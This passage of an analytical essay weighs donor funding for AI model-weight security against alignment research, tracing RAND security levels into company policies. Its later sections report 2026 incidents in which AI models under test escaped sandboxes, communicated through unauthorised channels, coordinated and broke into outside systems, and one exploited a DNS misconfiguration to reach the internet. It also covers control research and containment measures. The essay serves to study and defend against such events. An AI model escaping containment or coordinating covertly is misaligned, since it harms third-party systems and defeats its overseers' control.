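
Redwood Research, a non-profit that develops ways to control AI models even if the models try to evade their safeguards, received about $26 million in general support from 2021 to 2023. FAR.AI received about $29 million in 2025. These two grantees alone received about $55 million, which is nearly seven times the narrow security total and one and a half times the middle one, but only two-thirds of the broad one.

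Adding the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend through its 2025 call for technical safety research could bring the alignment figure to $95 million, almost 12 times the narrow total. Some of FAR.AI's money may have come through that call, so the $95 million may count some funding twice.

This sum omits many smaller alignment grants. In early 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy listed a $1,557,000 grant to Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models develop during training. That grant was larger than all the narrow security grants, excluding Pattern Labs, combined.

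The fullest public tally for earlier years is *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, by a blogger who writes as 22tom (2024). In October 2024, 22tom downloaded Open Philanthropy's grant list, removed policy grants and sorted the rest by subject, usually from the grant's name alone. Excluding evaluations and benchmarks, the tally gives $62.1 million for 2022, $43.4 million for 2023 and a projected $10.8 million for 2024. These totals include interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), robustness, forecasting and some training, as well as alignment in the strict sense.

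The best figure for 2025 is more than $150 million in grants by Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. It comes from MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for trainee grantmakers. Adding this to 22tom's figures gives about $266 million for the four years.

That total may be too high, because the 2025 figure doesn't exclude evaluations. In 2024, evaluations made up 68 per cent of the technical grants in 22tom's tally. If they made up the same share in 2025, $48 million of that year's money went to other technical work, and the four-year total falls to about $164 million.

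| Security count | Security total | Ratio if alignment received $164 million | Ratio if alignment received $266 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $8.2 million | 20 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
| Middle | $36.5 million | 4.5 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Broad | $81.6 million | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The security totals include about half a million dollars from before 2022, too little to affect the ratios. Policy work matters more, because the broad ratio counts it only in the security total and so favours security. The alignment total excludes two grants that Open Philanthropy also listed in early 2025, $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford and $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

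Grants can also be compared with Coefficient Giving's yearly totals, which avoids having to define alignment. It committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. The middle-count grants from that year, to OpenMined, Berkeley, Illinois and Conjecture, total $15.2 million, or about 4 per cent of that sum. The only narrow-count grant, Conjecture's, was less than 0.1 per cent.

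### What could change the result

Unpublished grants could easily change the size of the narrow ratio, since a single $8 million security grant would halve it. But they are very unlikely to reverse it. That would take more than $150 million in unpublished security grants from Coefficient Giving if the lower alignment estimate is right, and about $258 million if the higher one is. The second figure is half of everything Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025.

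The discretionary gifts to RAND create a similar uncertainty within the public record, because nobody outside RAND and its funder can tell how much of the $32 million paid for work on protecting model weights. If a tenth did, the narrow total would be $11.4 million and the higher ratio about 23 to 1.

Multi-year awards make single-year comparisons unreliable, because the whole sum appears in the year of the award. OpenMined's $10.9 million covers two years and Berkeley's $3.4 million covers three. Spread evenly over their terms, the four security grants of 2025 would come to roughly $7 million a year. Alignment grants have the same problem, so comparing totals over several years is safer than comparing 2025 alone.

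Counting regrants can inflate the total for either field. *Grantmaking*, a page on FAR.AI's website, describes awards to academics and independent researchers from a $12 million grant by Open Philanthropy. Adding those awards to the original grant could produce a total of $24 million, twice what donors paid. The estimates above avoid this by counting only payments from Coefficient Giving.

Some grants can count as both security and technical safety. Most of the evaluation money in 22tom's 2024 figures came through the call that funded the Stanford and New York benchmarks, so the alignment total for that year leaves evaluations out. The totals for 2023 and 2025 may still include grants to OpenMined, Berkeley and Illinois. Removing all of these grants from the alignment totals would reduce the higher middle ratio only from about 7.3 to 6.7.

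The definition of alignment research affects the comparison more. Five of the 21 research areas in the $40 million call, including backdoors and ways to erase a model's knowledge of hacking, belong to a group that borrows an exercise from computer security, in which one team tries to make a model behave safely and another tries to break it. If each area received an equal share, this group would get about $9.5 million, more than the whole narrow security count. Counting that sum as security instead of alignment funding would reduce the higher narrow ratio from 33 to about 15.

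Open Philanthropy had long linked AI security with alignment. In 2018 it gave $100,000 for machine learning security research by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr at Stanford. It said such research tests a model's worst-case performance and could help ensure that models are "doing the right thing". The grant's description puts it in the narrow count, but an alignment researcher could reasonably classify it as alignment funding too.

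The alignment total is probably too low. The tally includes $28 million in technical grants for the first ten months of 2024, while Coefficient Giving later reported $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied to 22tom that some approved grants weren't on the website yet. The tally also leaves out training grants that Open Philanthropy filed under general catastrophic risk. Some of the missing money may have gone to security, but if most of it went to alignment research and training, the true ratios are higher than the table shows.

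### The scale of the whole field

Coefficient Giving is so much larger than other donors that its choices largely determine the overall balance. Its public database lists 226 AI grants for 2025, totaling about $400 million. This is more than the $351 million it reported for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, probably because the database also includes policy grants and some grants for catastrophic risk in general.

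| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
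| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |

Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and Manifund is a platform where independent grantmakers publish their decisions. Lightcone Commons is a new fund that uses the same method as Tallinn's. Most of the figures are rough estimates. Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is based on the assumption that Longview will direct as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. Some money is counted twice because Moskovitz and Tallinn helped finance Lightcone Commons.

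Subject to those reservations, the funders' total giving was about $540 million in 2025 and may be $1.8 billion in 2026. If security grants, by the middle count, keep their 4 per cent share of Coefficient Giving's budget, they will total about $43 million in 2026, more than all the middle-count grants since 2018 combined.

These totals are hard to reconcile with an estimate Coefficient Giving published in October 2025, that donors gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion for climate in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. But Coefficient Giving committed only $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and Longview directed less than $30 million. Policy grants, unpublished gifts and other donors would have to account for at least another $250 million.

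They may have done so if the comparison used a broad definition of AI safety, but a loose estimate seems more likely. The climate figure is 17 to 28 times the $540 million for 2025, so "about 20 times" fits that year better than 2024. The comparison is too rough to show whether AI funding was closer to $300 million or $600 million, and it gives no separate figure for security.

Smaller funders don't reverse the balance. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* divides $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year among four subjects, one of which is security. The Frontier Model Forum's latest grants include the hacking studies and Apollo Research's work on monitors to catch AI models that secretly work against their users.

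Public money widens the gap between alignment and security funding. Britain's AI Security Institute has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project from backers that include governments, companies and foundations, and has announced the first 60 awards. Even at one dollar to the pound, the £27 million would be more than three times the narrow security total.

### Too few applicants

Coefficient Giving blames much of the shortfall on a lack of promising applications. In late 2025, its AI governance team listed work it wanted to fund but for which there was no significant project. Two examples were meant to protect model weights: software that would let a developer build and run nearly everything inside a confidential computing environment, and network routers that could better detect and block attempts to copy the weights out.

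This is good evidence that the funder wants more security projects, since it was asking for particular tools it couldn't find anyone to build. But Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that its staff had also been surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects they found in his field. A shortage of applicants can therefore explain why security receives less than alignment only if the shortage is worse in security.

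The shortage of applicants is probably worse in AI security than in alignment, partly because the funder spent years developing people and organisations that could apply for alignment grants. Berger and Oehlsen write that its early AI work focused on building institutions and training people. By 2021, an organisation such as Redwood could use millions of dollars a year, while an engineer with an idea for a safer router would have had to give up an industry salary and start an organisation first.

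Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals gave alignment researchers much more guidance on what would win a grant than they gave security specialists. For alignment, Open Philanthropy published project ideas and eligibility rules for each of its 21 areas and marked its favourites. It invited security work mainly through a broader call on AI governance. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, that call included cybersecurity for model weights. Open Philanthropy said that other philanthropists might also fund strong applications, though each gave far less than it did. A security call as detailed as the alignment one, with topics such as router and secure enclave design, would be a cheap way to find out how many suitable applicants exist.

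New money alone won't solve this problem. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the 2026 announcement of a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, predicts that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and says that the field has too few organisations to use it. The new fund therefore plans to make fast, early grants and accept that some will fail. It focuses mainly on technical safety and governance, so security founders may benefit only if its staff count their work as part of either area.

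### Too few grantmakers

When nobody applies, a funder can look for a founder, shape a project around that person's strengths and persuade them to accept the money. Coefficient Giving says this has worked several times but takes far more staff time than renewing a grant or answering an application. In spring 2026 it told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without enough staff the money would often go unspent for another year.

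At that rate, one grantmaker working only on security could award nearly four times the narrow total in a year. Coefficient Giving has named information security among the areas where new staff might develop a strategy, and says a specialist post of this kind needs someone with experience. Open Philanthropy's failed search in 2018 and 2019 suggests such a post will be hard to fill.

Critics doubt that a staff shortage should hold up so much money. People hired by Tallinn's fund for a month or two recommend millions of dollars for organisations that Coefficient Giving also considers promising. The critics argue that Coefficient Giving, with about 70 people working on AI, should be able to do the same. Coefficient Giving replies that some of those organisations are deliberately seeking other donors or waiting for a review, and that Tallinn's fund mostly chooses among people who have already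 applied.

The reply is convincing for security. A temporary evaluator could probably decide within a month whether to give more money to Palisade, one of the organisations the critics named, but couldn't create a company to build secure routers in that time. The staff shortage and the lack of applicants are therefore closely connected, and both help explain the gap.

### Secrecy and the companies' own budgets

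Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the difference. Some security grants are probably missing from the public lists, since naming a recipient could help an attacker. But Coefficient Giving has publicly described the protection of model weights as a gap, which it would have little reason to do if it were secretly funding a large programme. The narrow count may be several million dollars too low because of hidden grants, but they probably don't explain most of the difference.

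Donors might also leave security to AI companies because the companies own the weights. Coefficient Giving doesn't take this view, and Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, argued against it in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk at an effective altruism conference. The companies also employ alignment researchers, so their ability to pay for security doesn't by itself justify treating the two fields differently.

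Donors still have a good reason not to aim for equal sums. An outside researcher can publish an alignment method that every developer may use, whereas much security spending goes to guards, buildings and engineers at one company. Donors can instead pay for things that several developers could share, such as the routers on Coefficient Giving's list, which no company has much reason to develop for its competitors.

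## What changed at AI companies and in government

A security grant reduces risk only if four steps succeed: the money produces something useful, developers or governments adopt it, adoption makes models harder to steal, and attackers then fail more often. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success, about one grant in four would get through them all. The grants have produced reports, software and tests. There is good public evidence that companies adopted RAND's security levels, much less about how well the levels protect real models, and almost none about whether attackers fail more often.

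### RAND's levels in company policies

RAND's security levels are easy to trace because a company that uses them has to name them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names three, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names one, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) names none. The closest European text is the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

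| Document | Security it names | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SL2 with additions, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model | No, and Google allows itself exceptions |
| Anthropic | SL4, as advice to the whole industry | No |
| OpenAI | General certifications, no RAND level | It describes how OpenAI meets binding laws |
| *Safety and Security Chapter* | An "adequate" level | Voluntary, but one way to meet a binding law |

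Google bases the security level it recommends on what a model can do. For models that could help people carry out severe chemical, biological or cyber attacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+", RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 once a model could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost.

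Google also borrowed some of RAND's reasoning. Google argues that the people who would gain most from help with biological weapons probably couldn't carry out a theft at the level of OC3, RAND's class for crime syndicates and insiders. Some states might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects defenders to automate too and concludes that higher security wouldn't justify the harm to innovation.

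Google has committed to less than RAND's security levels require. It follows the goals of each level but not the list of concrete measures, so its "SL3" may omit some of them. Google also allows itself to accept weaker security if that matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer allowed itself that exception, poor security at one company could justify poor security at all of them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new SL2+ standard but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

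Anthropic mentions SL4 twice, both times in recommendations for the industry that it says it can't commit to following alone. One covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and the other covers models that could automate AI research. For the first kind of model, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. For the second, it promises ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. Some of its other promises depend on what its competitors do. For example, if it has clear evidence that it is alone in the lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or it loses the lead.

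Anthropic took a target from RAND's study. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it didn't promise to reach that target alone, citing RAND's judgement that protection against the strongest states wasn't yet possible.

Google likewise says the whole field must take on SL4 together. More detailed standards won't remove this obstacle, because both companies already have a target but no assurance that their competitors will also pay to meet it.

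### What the law requires

OpenAI wrote its framework to comply with the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. For security, it relies on ISO 27001 and related standards for managing information security at any company, and on SOC 2 audits of whether its controls work as described. OpenAI evidently believes it can comply with both without naming a RAND level.

The Code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" against theft and unauthorised access throughout a model's life, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Signatories also accept that they will often need to use at least the state of the art. CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways. The Act itself is binding,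 and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

An earlier draft of the Code was probably more specific. One version of METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a model policy for developers to copy, asks for security "meeting at least RAND SL3". METR apparently based it on the third draft of the Code, and released another version, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), after the final Code came out. If METR took the level from the draft, RAND's scale nearly became part of a text with legal weight before the drafters chose vaguer wording.

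American federal policy has been less stable. President Biden's 2023 order, for which RAND staff had supplied drafts, required some developers to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

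### How well companies protect their models

A company that names SL3 in a policy hasn't necessarily reached it. OpenAI says it encrypts its weights, limits how fast authorised staff can query unreleased models, and uses controls such as multi-person approval. Some of these measures appear on RAND's list for SL3, but having a few of them isn't enough to reach that level. OpenAI also doesn't specify which class of attacker it expects to stop.

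The best-known outside estimate of AI companies' security is old and informal. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed in February 2024 that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. As an example of what a company at that level might face, he described Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft. It got into Nvidia by deceiving people and needed no advanced hacking tools.

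The Institute for Security and Technology says on its SL5 Task Force page that the best current practice doesn't reach SL5. It thinks companies will probably automate AI research before reaching it. The Task Force exists to close this gap, so it has a reason to stress it, but Nevo and colleagues also judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and none of the three companies claims in its framework to have reached it.

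Google and Anthropic recommend roughly SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, whereas Ladish and the Task Force want SL5. Only SL5 is meant to stop a leading state that makes stealing the model a top priority. Ladish thinks it is realistic to expect such attacks. Anthropic would set the level by the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety agreement, so SL4 might be enough if the main rival states joined an agreement and kept to it.

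Outsiders can't check much of this because they generally don't see the results of attacks that companies commission on their own systems, how many people can access the weights, or the intrusions that companies chose not to disclose. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), AI Lab Watch asked OpenAI for transparent outside audits, or at least for statements that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. It also noted that OpenAI had previously declined to share security incidents.

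Some outside scrutiny is coming, but little of it concerns theft. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months on its models' risks and defences, with some parts removed for security. It must seek an outside review if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge. Anthropic will also pay for a review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its procedures, but this review will not assess how well the procedures worked.

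In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations deep access to its systems. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers, Goodfire will study models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of these descriptions includes an attempt to steal OpenAI's model weights. A donor could pay a qualified team to make that attempt, but OpenAI would have to give the team access.

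Without such tests, a lack of reported thefts is poor evidence of good security, because a company that noticed no attacks would look the same from outside as one that stopped them all. Ladish expected in 2024 that a state had already stolen a leading model's weights, but nobody has confirmed this. So the public evidence can't show whether grants have made successful thefts rarer.

### The models that got out in 2026

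The clearest public evidence about security at AI companies came from their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had got past the controls separating them from the internet and broken into parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. A fuller report in August described agents that communicated through unauthorised channels, worked together and entered several outside systems, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an article by a manager at a security company.

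Two months before the attack, OpenAI had listed "sandboxed" models with "restricted egress by default" among its protections, meaning that models ran in confined environments with limited ways to send data out. That control may have been in place, but it failed. Measures listed in other companies' frameworks may not work in practice either.

A second escape at OpenAI followed on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a faulty configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

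Other developers also had incidents, though several involved test environments run by Irregular that already had open access to the internet. ITPro mentions the hacking of an Australian government website, as well as a lawsuit in which California alleges 80 cases of "loss of control" at OpenAI. No court has tested that number, and the cases may vary greatly in seriousness.

OpenAI made larger changes after these failures than any that public documents link to a security grant. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the July incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at that threshold even during development. OpenAI postponed its largest planned training run of one kind and tightened network access, according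 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the new arrangement. Each model has limited privileges and runs in a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. ITHome adds that staff can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

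### Keeping thieves out and models in

Some measures both stop thieves and contain models. Disconnecting a cluster from the internet makes it harder for a thief to get in and for a model to get out. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive operation hinders a corrupt employee or a model that has taken over one employee's account. RAND's SL5 likewise includes completely isolating the weights when they are not in production use. But OpenAI attributes its change to the Hugging Face incident, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the donors' work influenced it.

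Other measures work against only one of the two dangers. A limit on outgoing data, for example, can protect a model's weights but does almost nothing to protect a company like Hugging Face from an attack. With a cap of 32 kilobytes per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about a year, whether a spy or the model itself was sending the copy, but a 10-kilobyte attack program would get out in a third of a second.

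A foreign spy usually has to break into a developer's systems, whereas a model already runs inside them, and its normal work may include writing and running code. Defences against insiders are a better match, but an employer can interview employees and check their past, while a developer may run hundreds of copies of a model that can coordinate within minutes. Google acknowledges that RAND's scale wasn't specifically designed for models that copy themselves out of those systems, but uses it for that purpose because it knows of no more useful reference.

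Isolation has to end when people start using the model. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the internet, the company's messages and its code, and OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring. So a developer that wants a model to be useful and contained needs alignment research as well as security engineering, although donors often fund the two separately.

### The funder's list of successes

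In October 2025 Coefficient Giving listed Cybench, the Stanford hacking benchmark, among what it saw as the achievements of its AI grants, confirming that it had helped fund the benchmark. It called Cybench a "key fixture" in tests of new models before release. Anthropic's use of the benchmark in 2025 supports this, but developers have since needed harder tests, and using a test doesn't by itself make a model safer.

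The funder claims less about its work on model weights than the evidence would allow. It lists its support for RAND and the Center for a New American Security under early-stage research and doesn't mention that Google and Anthropic now use RAND's security levels. However, only circumstantial evidence connects the gifts to RAND's study, so the adoption is better evidence of the study's influence than of the funder's.

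The list also includes Theorem, which began as a research non-profit and became a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator. It develops formal verification, a way to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. This could remove flaws from code that AI models write. Coefficient Giving mentions the company's backing but no measured reduction in flaws, so the entry shows little beyond an investor's interest.

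Redwood Research's work on controlling AI models is one of the most relevant entries, though it isn't normally counted as security. Coefficient Giving says such work now takes place at Britain's AI Security Institute. After the escapes of 2026, this research may be more useful for containing models than many grants with "security" in the title. It also makes alignment and security spending harder to compare, because some alignment money paid for protection against attacks by AI.

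The list comes from an appeal for donors, so it favours good results. Even so, it includes no claim that any company improved its security because of a grant or that any theft failed. Coefficient Giving could make a stronger case by asking security teams at several developers which funded work they have used and what they would have done without it, then publishing the answers without naming the companies.

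### What would have happened without the grants

AI companies had begun to act on safety and security before RAND finished its study. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's first policy dates from the same month, eight months before RAND's final report. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by February 2024, as Ladish said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. RAND's 2023 interim report may have encouraged some of these changes but can't have started them.

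RAND's own contribution was probably a common scale. OpenAI's framework gives a rough idea of what company policies might look like without one. From OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate, an outsider can tell that the company manages security in an organised way, but not whether it could stop a crime syndicate. If Google says that a model needs SL3, an outsider can ask whether Google's security could stop one, though Google doesn't have to answer.

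Without RAND's report, someone else would probably have produced a scale eventually. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation presented its own framework for data centre security in July 2026, 26 months after the report. If it would have done so without RAND's work, the report made a usable scale available about two years earlier. The gain was larger if the government built on RAND's work, and smaller if the companies would have agreed on a scale among themselves. A reasonable guess is one to three years, during which companies wrote many of their first policies.

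The grants probably did less to speed up work on tests and tools. Irregular raised $80 million from investors 19 months after its grant, and developers were paying for its work, so it might well have grown without the grant. AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute also needed hacking tests, and other teams were building them. The Stanford grant may have helped Cybench come out some months earlier, which is useful in a fast-moving field but hard to distinguish from no effect.

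A small effect could justify the RAND gifts. OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. RAND received $18.5 million of these gifts before its study came out. Even if the study had cost all of that, it would have been worth the money if it reduced the chance of one $1 billion disaster by about two percentage points. This calculation doesn't show that the study had such an effect.

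The SL5 work is the hardest to replace. Ladish thought companies' incentives might take them to SL3 and in some cases SL4, but were very unlikely to take them further. He guessed that strong enough security could cost about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't. Investors have little reason to fund a standard that their companies would rather not meet, and a government that wanted one would need years to write it. Donors therefore probably made the most difference to whether an SL5 standard exists. However, Google's and Anthropic's policies stop at SL4. If donors want companies to use the standard, they will also have to support laws or agreements that would make competitors pay the same cost.
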